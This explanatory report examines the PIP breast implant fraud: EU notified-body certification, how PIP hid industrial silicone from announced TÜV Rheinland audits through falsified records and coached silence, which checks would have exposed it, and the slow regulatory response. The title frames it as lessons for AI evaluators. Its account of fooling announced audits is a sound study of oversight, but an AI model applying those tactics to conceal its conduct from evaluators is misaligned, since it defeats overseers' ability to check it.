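# The PIP breast implant scandal: how certification failed, what Europe changed, and what it implies for AI evaluators

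## How European medical device certification worked before 2010

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French breast implant manufacturer based in La Seyne-sur-Mer and founded by Jean-Claude Mas in 1991. For about nine years, until March 2010, PIP sold implants filled with an industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body. During that time TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, certified that PIP's quality system met European rules. AFSSAPS, the French agency for the safety of health products (later renamed ANSM), inspected the company from 16 to 18 March 2010 and suspended the sale, export and use of its silicone gel implants on 29 March. By then about 30,000 women in France had them, according to ANSM's *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013). A journal article, *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*, gives a worldwide figure of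 more than 400,000.

PIP itself had hired TÜV Rheinland, as manufacturers were expected to do under the Medical Devices Directive (Council of the European Communities, *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices*, 1993). From 14 June 1998, every medical device on the European market had to carry the CE mark, except for special cases such as custom-made devices. The mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. A device with the mark could be sold in every member state without prior approval from a government agency.

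### Why Europe relied on private certifiers

European medical device certification grew out of efforts to open borders to trade. Eleanor Sharpston (2016), in *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, her advisory opinion to the EU's Court of Justice in a patient's suit against TÜV Rheinland, traces it to the court's *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, which limited the grounds on which one member state could keep out another's goods. Governments then needed a reason to trust products they had not checked. In 1985 the Council settled on the "new approach", in which legislation would set only the essential safety requirements and harmonised technical standards would supply the detail. Authorities would presume that a product made to those standards met the requirements. For risky products, an independent organisation called a notified body would have to take part in the assessment.

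The rules were different for medicines, and for breast implants in the United States. There the Food and Drug Administration required clinical studies before it would let silicone gel implants back on the market. It approved two manufacturers in November 2006 and never approved PIP's gel implants. *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires* (2012), a joint report by the French health ministry's public health directorate, the Direction générale de la santé, and the regulator, AFSSAPS, provides these facts. It also says that under the European system, public authorities confined themselves to essentials and left manufacturers wide latitude and the responsibility that came with it.

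### Who did what

The manufacturer had primary responsibility. It wrote the technical documentation, chose one of the assessment procedures allowed for its type of product, signed the declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the device. For devices above the lowest risk class, it also needed a certificate from a notified body.

Article 11 let a manufacturer apply to "a body of his choice" anywhere in the EU, provided a member state had designated that body for the task. The manufacturer signed a contract with the body and paid for its work. The Council knew that this created a conflict of interest and wrote some protections into Annex XI, the list of criteria for notified bodies. Staff could not design, make, supply or use the devices they inspected. They had to be free of financial pressure, and their pay could not depend on the number or results of their inspections. A manufacturer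 also had to declare in writing that it had not applied to a second body for the same quality system, which stopped it from making two applications at once and keeping the more favourable decision.

These rules dealt with individual inspectors' pay better than with the notified body's commercial incentives. Certificates for quality systems and designs lasted at most five years. The manufacturer could then apply for an extension, but nothing in the directive stopped it from switching to another notified body instead. A notified body known for being difficult could expect to lose some clients.

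Member states were supposed to oversee the notified bodies. A designating authority in each country assessed candidates against the criteria in Annex XI and reported its choices to the European Commission, which gave each body an identification number and published the list. If a body stopped meeting the criteria, its government had to withdraw the designation. But Article 16 of the 1993 text set no timetable for checking whether bodies still met the criteria, and it provided for no outside review of how governments had applied them.

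The competent authority policed devices already on the market. It collected reports of malfunctions and injuries, could inspect manufacturers and test products, and could order dangerous devices off the market even if they had a valid CE mark. In France, one agency, AFSSAPS, was both the competent authority and the designating authority. But each notified body answered to the authority of the country where it was established. TÜV Rheinland, which audited PIP's factory in France, therefore answered to the German authority, and AFSSAPS had no authority over it.

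National authorities did not routinely see audit reports. Notified bodies sent them to the manufacturer, and the directive did not provide for passing assessment files automatically to any authority, as the Direction générale de la santé and AFSSAPS point out. The French authorities did not have the documents on TÜV Rheinland's first certification of PIP, in 1997, until long afterwards.

Competent authorities had real power, and France used it more than any other member state. In May 1995 it suspended sales of breast implants filled with anything but saline, with some exceptions, and it renewed the suspension until 2000. In December 2000 AFSSAPS began judging each manufacturer separately. It suspended PIP's gel implants until the company supplied better data on how much silicone seeped through an intact shell and whether the filling was compatible with living tissue. Over the following months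 PIP sent in test results, including a test on the raw material from NuSil, the supplier of the gel named in its technical file. On 1 March 2001 the agency wrote that it could lift the suspension based on what the company had sent. ANSM dates PIP's sales of silicone gel implants from 2001.

### Risk classes and the change of 2003

A notified body's scrutiny of a device depended on the device's risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III). The Council based these classes on how vulnerable the human body was to the device. For most class I products, the manufacturer could declare conformity alone. For class IIa, a notified body had to be involved at the production stage, and for classes IIb and III it had to check both design and manufacture. Class III was for the most critical devices, which needed explicit authorisation before sale.

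The general rule for implants (Rule 8 of Annex IX) put devices meant to stay in the body in class IIb. A device moved up to class III if, for example, it touched the heart or the central nervous system, or if the body absorbed it. Breast implants met none of these conditions, so they started in class IIb.

A class IIb manufacturer could therefore use the directive's main quality-system procedure, Annex II, without Section 4, under which the notified body examines the design dossier (the file describing a device, its materials and the evidence for its safety). The auditors would find design specifications among the quality system papers, but they did not have to examine the design of the particular implant or issue a certificate for it. TÜV Rheinland's certificate for PIP covered gel implants from June 1999, more than four years before anyone had to examine the implants' design dossier.

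After France and the United Kingdom asked for a stricter classification, *Commission Directive 2003/12/EC* (2003) moved breast implants, including PIP's gel implants, to class III, the highest risk class in European law. Its stated reason was that notified bodies should examine the design dossier. Member states had to apply the change from 1 September 2003, and implants already on the market had to be reassessed as class III devices before 1 March 2004.

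The reform added an examination of what the manufacturer said it would make, but no check on the finished implants or the drums of silicone in the factory.

### The Annex II route, step by step

Annex II was titled "full quality assurance system". A quality system is a manufacturer's set of documented procedures for design, purchasing, production, testing and complaints. The manufacturer first applied to a notified body of its choice to assess this system. In its application, it submitted the documentation and promised in writing to follow the system once approved, keep it adequate, review experience with devices already sold, and report serious incidents to the authorities immediately.

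The documentation had to describe who was responsible for quality, how the company verified its designs, what tests it ran before, during and after manufacture, and how often. It also had to cover purchasing, so TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's procedure for buying silicone.

The notified body then audited the manufacturer's quality system. At least one member of the audit team needed past experience of assessing the technology concerned, and the team had to inspect the manufacturer's premises and, "in duly substantiated cases", those of its suppliers. The notified body had to presume that a system was good enough if it followed the relevant harmonised standards. TÜV Rheinland first audited PIP on 15 and 16 July 1997 and certified its system that October.

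The manufacturer of a class III device also had to apply separately for an examination of the design. It submitted the dossier, and the notified body could ask for further tests or proof before deciding. A successful manufacturer received two certificates, one for the quality system and one for the design. It could then sign its declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark, with the notified body's number beside it.

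The notified body then carried out surveillance to ensure that the manufacturer kept to the approved system. The directive required it to inspect "periodically" but did not define the word. The French report describes yearly audits as the general practice. Sharpston lists eight visits to PIP before December 2008, when the patient in the case had her operation. Two took place within four months around the turn of 2001, nearly two years passed between the visits of December 2001 and November 2003, and the list has none between March 2006 and the operation.

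The manufacturer also had to report any substantial change to its quality system, and any change to an approved design that could affect safety, for the notified body to assess. A new filling material clearly came under this rule. But the rule relied on the manufacturer to disclose such changes, and PIP concealed its silicone from the auditors.

### What a notified body could do and what it had to do

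The Council used "must" for some of the notified body's tasks and "may" for others. The table lists the main ones for a class III manufacturer using Annex II.

| Stage | The notified body had to | The notified body could |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system approval | Audit the system and inspect the manufacturer's premises | Demand any further information, where it could justify the request |
| Design examination | Examine the design dossier | Ask for more tests or proof |
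| Surveillance | Inspect periodically and give the manufacturer a report | Visit without notice, and run or order tests during the visit where necessary |
| Finding a breach | Suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the manufacturer put matters right | |

The last row comes from a later amendment to Article 16. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) quotes the version of the article that applied to the case.

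PIP had to authorise "all the necessary inspections" and give TÜV Rheinland all relevant information. TÜV Rheinland could also visit unannounced, without suspecting a problem or getting a regulator's permission. In the period the court considered, it made eight visits and gave notice of all of them. The court later held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect without notice, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

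Notified bodies could make surprise visits to manufacturers but did not have to, and they had commercial reasons not to. The visits cost money and annoyed clients, so a notified body that made them regularly would have offered a more expensive and less pleasant service than its competitors, for a certificate with the same legal effect. Requiring every notified body to make them would have removed that disadvantage. The changes made by a 2007 amending directive came too late to matter here, because they applied only from 21 March 2010, three days after the AFSSAPS inspectors left PIP.

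### Certifying a system and testing a product

A notified body could complete the Annex II procedure for a class III implant without testing any implants. Its certificate meant that the manufacturer had suitable procedures and, as far as the auditors could tell, followed them. The manufacturer's own controls were meant to guarantee that each implant contained the right gel.

The directive did contain a route based on testing products. Under Annex III, a notified body examined and tested a representative specimen, the "type". If the manufacturer combined this with Annex IV, the body then tested either every unit or a random sample from each batch. The directive specified that a batch with a defect rate somewhere between 3% and 7% should have only a 5% chance of passing the sampling test. If inspectors accept a large batch only when every sampled unit passes, the sample size *n* for a defect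 rate *p* follows from (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 99 units at 3% and 42 at 7%.

If every implant in a batch holds the wrong gel, testing one is enough to detect it, as long as the test identifies the gel. A test of shell strength might well miss the substitution. Testing the type specimen would have given weaker protection than testing a batch sample, because the manufacturer supplies the specimen and can make that one properly.

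There were decent reasons to audit quality systems rather than test products. Many tests destroy the product, and testing a sample finds only the faults that testers look for, whereas good process control covers every unit. Even Annex IV excluded sterility from its product tests and required manufacturers of sterile devices to use quality assurance for it. The Annex II approach is probably the better of the two for an honest company whose main problem is error.

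An Annex II audit is poor at catching a company that lies, because the auditor compares the factory with the factory's own documents. Manufacturers of Class III devices could choose between Annex II and the type-examination route, so PIP could choose Annex II, under which no outsider had to open an implant.

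## How PIP hid the industrial silicone from its auditors

PIP told TÜV Rheinland that it filled its implants with a medical silicone gel from NuSil, an American manufacturer. But for most of the 2000s, it filled most of them with a gel its own staff mixed from industrial ingredients. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited six times in those years and approved PIP's quality system every time.

### The two gels

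NuSil's gel, MED3-6300, came as two components that PIP had to mix in a ratio of three to one. A platinum catalyst then linked the reactive silicone chains into a network that held an unreactive oil in place. This account comes from AFSSAPS's *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), the English version of the French authorities' joint report. The report also gives the two recipes, known as PIP 1 and PIP 2, that PIP handed over after the 2010 inspection. PIP switched from the first to the second in June 2008.

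| Ingredient | PIP 1 | PIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreactive silicone oil (Silop W1000 or Rhodorsil 47V1000) | 29 kg | 29 kg |
| Reactive silicone oil (Silop U165) | 1.35 kg | 2.68 kg |
| Rhodorsil RTV 141, part A | 350 g | 140 g |
| Rhodorsil RTV 141, part B | 65 g | 140 g |

The unreactive oil made up about 94% of PIP 1 and 91% of PIP 2 by weight, and it could not set by itself. The RTV 141 was supposed to do the cross-linking. Its manufacturer sold it to protect electronic components and recommended ten parts of A to one of B, but PIP used about five to one in PIP 1 and equal parts in PIP 2. Chemists who later examined PIP's mixtures found little or no cross-linking. The reactive oil had thickened the mixture without turning it into a proper gel.

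PIP bought these ingredients from distributors of industrial chemicals. The manufacturers, Momentive and Bluestar, had not intended them for implants or done the studies needed for that use. ANSM's *Verdict du procès PIP dans le cadre du volet « tromperie / escroquerie »* (2013) describes the filling as a silicone oil not authorised for medical use. PIP had no evidence that its gel was safe in the body and no written procedure for making it. In March 2010 an employee had to explain to AFSSAPS by email how he used to make it. The gel varied a good deal from batch to batch.

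PIP's gel was cheaper than NuSil's, according to the police investigation described in *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (Rosnoblet and Thomas, 2018).

### When PIP switched, and in which implants

Jean-Claude Mas said in a statement on 18 March 2010 that he had "always used" PIP's own gel in the smooth and textured implants. Criminal investigators dated its first use later, to October 2002. That date appears in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, on TÜV Rheinland's liability.

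The evidence from 2001 fits the later date. AFSSAPS inspectors who visited the factory that June found only NuSil's gel. They made PIP withdraw a batch because its staff had mixed the two NuSil components at 2.7 to 1. The agency's laboratories also tested five gel implants and concluded that they held only NuSil's gel, but this is weaker evidence than the inspection because PIP chose which implants to send. Investigators found that PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, so October 2002 is probably about right.

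The share of implants with the wrong gel is harder to establish. AFSSAPS concluded that nearly all the gel PIP had used while its implants were on sale was non-compliant. PIP maintained that its micro-textured and asymmetrical models had contained NuSil's gel since April 2006, and laboratories did find undiluted NuSil gel in some of the implants they tested. PIP had concealed the data linking each batch to its ingredients, so the only way to be sure which gel an implant contained was to analyse it. PIP's labels were also unreliable, as one gel marked PIP 1 had the chemical profile of PIP 2.

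The genuine gel gave PIP a real supplier, real invoices and some implants that would have passed any test.

### TÜV Rheinland's visits

AFSSAPS lists thirteen audits, twelve of them from 1997 onwards.

| Dates | Type of audit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 October 1996 | Pre-certification | No certificate yet |
| 15–16 July 1997 | Certification | First certificate issued on 22 October |
| 19 October 1998 | Surveillance | Certificate maintained |
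| 18–19 January 2000 | Surveillance | Certificate maintained |
| 21–22 November 2000 | Surveillance | Certificate maintained |
| 6 December 2001 | Surveillance | Certificate maintained |
| 16–18 July 2002 | Recertification | New certificate issued on 17 October, the month in which investigators date the start of the fraud |
| 24–25 November 2003 | Surveillance | Included work on the design dossier |
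| 24–26 November 2004 | Surveillance | PIP bought no NuSil gel that year |
| 27–29 March 2006 | Surveillance | Certificate maintained |
| 4–7 September 2007 | Recertification | New certificate issued on 13 December |
| 18–20 February 2009 | Surveillance | Certificate maintained |
| 25–27 January 2010 | Surveillance | Seven weeks before the AFSSAPS inspection |

Other counts differ slightly. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* also gives thirteen checks but dates them all after October 1997, whereas AFSSAPS lists only eleven after that date. Sharpston's list of eight visits omits the recertification audits of 2002 and 2007 and includes a visit around the start of 2001 that AFSSAPS does not record.

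The six audits after October 2002 totaled eighteen days in the factory over nearly seven and a half years. They were supposed to be roughly annual, but three of the gaps lasted sixteen months or more. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland France, a company in the same group, carried out the audits or took part in them as subcontractors.

### What the 2004 design examination looked at

After breast implants moved to class III, PIP needed a design certificate as well as its quality system certificate. It submitted the design of its high-cohesion gel implants on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued the design certificate on 15 March, two weeks after the deadline for reassessing implants already on sale. TÜV Rheinland had already begun to assess the technical file at the audit of November 2003, so its assessment took longer than the nineteen days between submission and certification.

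PIP's design dossier named NuSil's gel as the filling, and its safety evidence was about that gel. The gel had done well in tests. In 2003, for example, NAMSA, an American laboratory, tested whether extracts of the gel caused mutations in bacteria or were toxic to mice. It also implanted the gel itself in rabbits' muscles for up to twelve weeks, and found no significant problems in any of the tests.

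The dossier could not show whether PIP was using NuSil's gel, and PIP bought none of it in 2004. TÜV Rheinland nevertheless issued a second design certificate, valid for five years, on 27 May 2009.

The examination did give TÜV Rheinland one useful piece of information: the exact gel that PIP was supposed to be buying, and from whom.

### An announced audit, from notice to report

PIP's management knew in advance when the auditors were coming. The Cour de cassation does not say how many days' notice they had, but it was enough time to hide the unapproved gel. Staff hid it only after learning of an audit, so they could work with it openly for the rest of the year.

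Mas told the police that his employees removed evidence of the industrial gel before each annual inspection, according to Lincoln Daily News' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal*. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP condamné 4 ans ferme Jean-Claude Mas fait appel* reports that all 120 employees knew about the fraud and kept quiet because they were afraid of Mas or of losing their jobs.

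PIP also falsified its records. It deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database, and its production batch records named NuSil's gel even when the implants contained something else. When AFSSAPS asked in January 2010 where PIP's raw materials came from, the company's reply of 22 January mentioned only NuSil's gel. TÜV Rheinland's last audit began three days later.

The French courts found that TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The auditors told police that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. TÜV Rheinland told the court that it reviewed documents, questioned employees and followed randomly chosen batches of implants to confirm that PIP ordered, received, checked and stored its materials as its procedures required.

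This method was unlikely to detect PIP's fraud. An auditor who picked out a NuSil order would have found a genuine order. An auditor who followed a batch of implants would have found a record that named NuSil's gel, and the employees who could have contradicted it were keeping quiet. Checking a sample of orders can show whether anything is wrong with those orders, but not that PIP had placed too few for the number of implants it made.

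The Toulon commercial court found that TÜV Rheinland had also never taken an implant from the production line to analyse its contents or visited NuSil. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*, the patient in the German case said that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records at all. That is hard to reconcile with the French finding about the purchasing department. The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked how PIP bought its materials but did not add up how much it had bought.

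Each surveillance audit ended with a report that the quality system was compliant and a decision to maintain the certificate.

### The missing gel

A material balance compares the raw material that a manufacturer has bought and has in stock with the amount it needs for the products it has made. The gel available for a year's production is

opening stock + purchases − closing stock.

The amount of gel a manufacturer needs is the number of implants it makes multiplied by the average amount in each, plus waste. If this is much more than the amount of approved gel it bought, the manufacturer must have used something else.

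In a hypothetical example, a factory makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. Its invoices show purchases of 10 tonnes, and its stock has not changed. The other 20 tonnes, enough for about 67,000 implants, are unaccounted for.

The auditor does not need precise figures to notice the shortfall. If the average implant held only 240 grams, the factory would still need 24 tonnes, and 14 would be missing. Stock from earlier years could explain the gap once, but the factory would have needed at least 20 tonnes of it at the start of the year, and as much again the next year. The method is much worse at finding small substitutions. If the factory had replaced 5% of its gel, the gap would be 1.5 tonnes, which an auditor could easily blame on a wrong estimate of the average weight.

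PIP's real records had a very large gap between gel purchases and implant production. In 2004 the company made about 20,000 high-cohesion gel implants but bought no NuSil gel, the only gel it had permission to use. At an illustrative 300 grams each, those implants would have needed 6 tonnes of gel. When TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory from 24 to 26 November that year, PIP had bought no NuSil gel for almost eleven months.

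The court's figure of 20,000 implants for 2004 looks low. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts PIP's sales from 2001 to 2010 at nearly a million, or more than 100,000 a year. Either PIP made far more implants in other years or the court's figure covers only part of its 2004 output. If PIP made more than 20,000 gel implants in 2004, even more gel was missing.

PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial silicone from its purchasing records, but the investigators found no falsification of the entries for NuSil's gel, either in the purchasing database or in the accounts. The company seems not to have expected anyone to compare those entries with its production. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), a press release from the regional appeal court, calls the mismatch between the two obvious and says an auditor could have seen it over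 several years.

### TÜV Rheinland's defence

TÜV Rheinland has always said that it did its job and that PIP deceived it. Soon after the discovery, it said its testers "were thoroughly deceived", according to Clinica's *TÜV "thoroughly deceived" by PIP over breast implant CE mark*. A spokesman quoted in FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* said the company had always complied with the applicable laws and regulations, and that PIP's fraud had harmed TÜV Rheinland as well as the women.

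Nobody seriously disputes the deception. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quatre ans de prison en appel pour le patron des prothèses mammaires* reports that a French appeal court convicted Mas of defrauding TÜV Rheinland over the composition of the gel. The conviction does not settle much about the quality of the audits, because TÜV Rheinland could have been both deceived and careless.

TÜV's better argument, which it made to the Cour de cassation, was that the professional standards for notified bodies called for periodic audits and checks by sampling. It said it had no duty to go through PIP's accounts to see whether PIP was buying enough gel unless it had some sign that the implants did not comply, and that it had no such sign. Notified bodies did not receive the rupture reports that surgeons sent to the authorities, and between 2002 and 2007 PIP's gel implants ruptured at a rate similar to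 other manufacturers' implants. The French courts rejected this defence, and the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held two TÜV companies at fault for a limited period.

TÜV Rheinland also argued that a material balance was complex. PIP bought many raw materials, including other silicones from NuSil, and made implants with other fillings. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for MED3-6300, separate the gel implants from the rest, work out how much gel they needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Without this work, a period with few or no orders would not prove anything.

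This is a fair description of the task, but it sounds like a day's work at most for someone with access to the records. For 2004, the auditor could have skipped most of it. A factory that is still making gel implants but has bought no gel since the new year must have a large stock, which the auditor could have asked to see.

The certifier has also pointed to how much checking it did, which Clinica describes as 10,000 pages of PIP documents and more than a dozen on-site audits. These numbers are less impressive than they sound. The documents were PIP's own and PIP had prepared for the audits, so reviewing another thousand pages would probably not have helped.

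TÜV Rheinland's lawyer, Olivier Gutkès, said after the 2013 criminal verdict that the company's mission did not allow it to foil a fraud on this scale. That is roughly right for the audit it carried out, but much less convincing given that the directive allowed a notified body to ask for further information, arrive without notice and have implants tested.

### Which checks would have worked

The most reliable check, and one of the cheapest, would have been for TÜV Rheinland to ask NuSil how much MED3-6300 it had delivered to PIP. The Cour de cassation endorsed the finding that this simple question would have confirmed that the implants contained something else. PIP could not edit NuSil's sales records, so to defeat the check it would have needed either NuSil's help or to buy the gel and throw it away, which would have wiped out the saving from using industrial silicone.

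A material balance from PIP's own records would also have worked, partly because PIP did not expect one. If auditors had run one every year, PIP would have had a reason to forge NuSil invoices or understate its production. The balance is therefore much more reliable when the auditor confirms the purchases with the supplier. AFSSAPS later recommended that inspectors routinely reconcile raw materials with finished products and check what companies paid for their materials, since a low price can indicate poor quality.

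The right laboratory tests could have identified the gel. AFSSAPS's chemists could tell NuSil's gel from both of PIP's recipes with size-exclusion chromatography, which separates molecules by size. Another common method, gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, distinguished PIP 2 from NuSil's gel but not PIP 1. A laboratory that relied on it alone would have passed PIP's implants until the recipe changed in 2008. Mechanical tests would have given mixed results, because the textured implants failed a test of how far the shell stretched before breaking, but both types passed the fatigue test.

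PIP could have sent a laboratory implants filled with NuSil's gel, but an auditor who picked implants at random from the warehouse would have been much harder to fool. Even if only half the stock had contained PIP's own gel, a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one such implant (1 − 0.5⁵). AFSSAPS contrasts the practice of notified bodies with that of its own inspectors, who choose the samples they take and can seal them on the spot.

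Interviews were less promising. The employees knew the truth, but they had strong reasons not to tell an auditor whom their employer had hired.

The French authorities disagree about whether unannounced inspections would have exposed the fraud. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held that they necessarily would have, and the Cour de cassation accepted its reasoning. AFSSAPS had written in 2012 that it was "not evident" that an unannounced inspection would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. The agency had an interest in the question, because it had not itself inspected PIP between 2001 and 2010.

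The courts' view is more convincing for a first surprise visit. A batch made to PIP's recipes yields about 31 kilograms of gel, enough for roughly 100 implants at 300 grams each. To fill 20,000 implants a year, the staff would have had to mix about four batches a week. An auditor who walked into the mixing room on an ordinary day and read the labels would have had a good chance of finding industrial silicone.

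Surprise visits would not necessarily have exposed the fraud. Staff could have kept an auditor waiting at reception while others moved the containers, and if such visits had been routine, PIP might have mixed its gel somewhere else. Knowing what to look for also helps an inspector. In March 2010 AFSSAPS discovered the fraud even though it had given PIP five days' notice. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the agency's inspector had received a photograph of the silicone containers the day before, and that six discarded ones turned up at the factory.

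## Warnings, discovery and harm to patients

French, American and British regulators had reasons to worry about PIP long before March 2010. Very little of what they knew reached TÜV Rheinland, and nearly all of it was about implants that broke or incidents that PIP reported badly, not about the gel inside.

### Early warnings

PIP's first recorded trouble came from implants without silicone gel. In April 1995 the French health ministry's hospitals directorate, which handled medical devices until AFSSAPS took over in 1999, stopped a clinical study of PIP's hydrogel implants. Several had ruptured, and PIP had not told the ministry. In August 1996 the directorate received anonymous letters and faxes suggesting that PIP was hiding other incidents and batch recalls. It alerted the Toulon prosecutor and ordered a local investigation. That December it suspended PIP's textured saline implants and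 ordered a recall, because the investigators had found a high risk of rupture at the patch that sealed the filling hole. *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires* lists these events in its chronology.

TÜV Rheinland carried out its pre-certification audit in October 1996, during this investigation. The French authorities held the file. Their English summary, DGS/AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012), mentions no contact with TÜV Rheinland about the investigation.

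The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP's factory in May 2000 and found at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice, according to TradeArabia's *FDA warned PIP on breast implants in 2000* (2011). On 22 June it sent Mas a warning letter that called PIP's saline implants "adulterated". American law applies that word to products made under inadequate controls, even if their ingredients are correct. But the FDA also wrote that the faults might be "symptomatic of serious underlying problems" in PIP's manufacturing and quality assurance, according to Medical Xpress' *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (2011).

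PIP's quality assurance was exactly what TÜV Rheinland had certified. The FDA had made the letter public in 2000, but its spokeswoman told Medical Xpress she could not confirm whether the agency had shared anything with France. AFSSAPS failed to take the American signals into account, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fraude et défaillances, le rapport PIP dévoile ses recommandations*. There is no sign that TÜV Rheinland read the letter either, although it could have. Its auditors visited in November 2000, five months after the letter, and maintained the certificate. The letter could not have exposed the industrial gel, which PIP probably started using two years later, but it was a good reason to trust PIP's paperwork less.

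Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), came closer to discovering the fraud. From 17 to 19 November 2003, its auditors examined how PIP designed, made and distributed its silicone gel implants, as the TGA's *Quality System Audit Report* records. The fraud was then about a year old, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors arrived five days later. In its document review, the TGA (2003) asked PIP to clarify the identity of the silicone in the implants' shells, but it did not discover the industrial gel. PIP had not chosen the TGA as its certifier, so this failure suggests that the weakness lay partly in this kind of audit and not only in who paid for it.

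### Surgeons' reports

The UK's competent authority, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), received 269 incident reports about PIP's silicone implants from 2001 to 2009, 240 of them about ruptures. *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants* (Howe, 2012) gives these figures in its review of how the MHRA and the health department handled the case. The French figures from DGS/AFSSAPS are lower, but they cover only reports from health professionals, whereas the British figures include reports from PIP itself.

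| Period | Ruptures reported to the MHRA | Ruptures reported by French professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2003 (from 2001 in the UK, 2000 in France) | 7 | 10 |
| 2004–2006 | 28 | 13 |
| 2007 | 46 | 6 |
| 2008 | 68 | 21 |
| 2009 | 91 | 29 |

Surgeons and PIP had reported ruptures in only about 0.3% of the roughly 84,000 gel implants PIP sold in the UK over those nine years.

The MHRA asked three surgeons about PIP in 2005 and 2006. The first described the "catastrophic disintegration" of two implants and offered to go through a large series of patients, but the MHRA has no record of accepting. The second suspected that PIP's implants ruptured more often than others and had stopped using them, although a check of the surgeon's own data had not confirmed the suspicion. The third wrote in December 2006 that there was a "definite problem", having replaced about twelve sets in a year, all less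 than three years old, and seen "countless" implants break while showing them to patients. This surgeon wanted PIP's implants off the market until they had been tested and offered more information, but the MHRA did not ask for the data.

It had settled on the theory that the shells tore along the edge of the patch. Howe found that it asked the surgeons about that theory rather than simply asking how many ruptures they were seeing.

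From November 2005 the MHRA also compared brands about every six months, and each time PIP's gel implants seemed to rupture more than expected, though the comparisons were based on very few reports. In December 2006 the MHRA had seven reports about PIP's implants, which had annual sales of about 6,250, and one about a competitor's, which had annual sales of about 4,870. Two more reports about the competitor's implants would have removed much of the difference.

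By January 2010 the MHRA had calculated that PIP's ruptured implants had lasted 43 months on average, compared with 55 and 59 for two other brands. PIP replied that ruptures had naturally jumped after its sales jumped in 2004. This reply was self-serving but partly valid, because if a brand has sold most of its implants in the past five years, most of its ruptures so far will be early ones, however good the implants are. A fair comparison would have used the share of each brand's implants that had ruptured by a given age. The MHRA sent PIP more questions on 18 March, the last day of the AFSSAPS inspection.

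### What TÜV Rheinland heard

Only one of these warnings is known to have reached TÜV Rheinland. In February 2007 an MHRA specialist complained to colleagues that PIP reported incidents late and drew conclusions that its evidence did not support. In April the MHRA raised this with the German authority, which passed it on to TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland promised to look into it at its next recertification audit. In November it replied, by the same route, that individual mistakes had caused the late reports and that the staff responsible were competent. The MHRA answered that it was reassured that "the process is now under control".

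The British complaint only slightly weakens TÜV Rheinland's defence that it had no warning sign, because the specialist had left out a suspicion about the quality of the shells and was pursuing that with PIP directly. Still, a certifier that hears its client investigates ruptures badly has a reason to look into the ruptures. Howe thought it reasonable for the MHRA to accept the reassurance, but the MHRA was relying on a certifier that was itself relying on PIP's records and staff.

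PIP reported more incidents after the audit. This was an improvement, but it meant nobody could tell how much of the rise after 2007 came from better reporting and how much from worse implants.

### The discovery

One French surgeon wrote to AFSSAPS repeatedly in 2008 and 2009 and got no reply. The agency analysed the 2008 reports only in mid-2009, once it had PIP's sales figures. It saw that ruptures were rising but judged the rate similar to other manufacturers'. Then one of the agency's experts passed on a tip-off about PIP. On 10 December 2009 the head of AFSSAPS emailed its devices division to say that a surgeon he knew, and several of that surgeon's colleagues, were seeing unusually early ruptures. Neither Howe nor DGS/AFSSAPS mentions anyone telling TÜV Rheinland about these alerts.

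AFSSAPS then moved fairly quickly. It summoned PIP to a meeting on 18 December and asked where its raw materials came from and whether it had changed suppliers. PIP blamed the ruptures on higher sales. The agency asked for the underlying data and found inconsistencies, and on 1 March 2010 its devices staff asked for an inspection as soon as possible. The inspectors arrived on 16 March and found the unapproved gel the next day, 14 weeks after the email. Howe describes the visit as unannounced, although PIP had received notice of it.

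AFSSAPS referred its findings to the prosecutor, as ANSM reports, and suspended the implants on 29 March. Surgeons could still implant them during the twelve days between the discovery and the suspension. The MHRA learned of the problem from the French press. It asked AFSSAPS about it on 26 March, and AFSSAPS said it should be able to provide more information on 30 March. The MHRA sent an alert to British surgeons on 31 March, skipping the usual 24-hour consultation to get it out before Easter. By then PIP was becoming insolvent.

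### Why the regulators were slow

Both official reviews were favourable to the regulators. Howe found no evidence that the MHRA had significantly failed to do its job, and DGS/AFSSAPS concluded that there were too few reports before 2009 to show that PIP's implants were worse than others. But Howe was a minister reviewing his own department and its agency, and AFSSAPS was both the French regulator and a co-author of the French report, so the reasons they gave are more useful than their conclusions.

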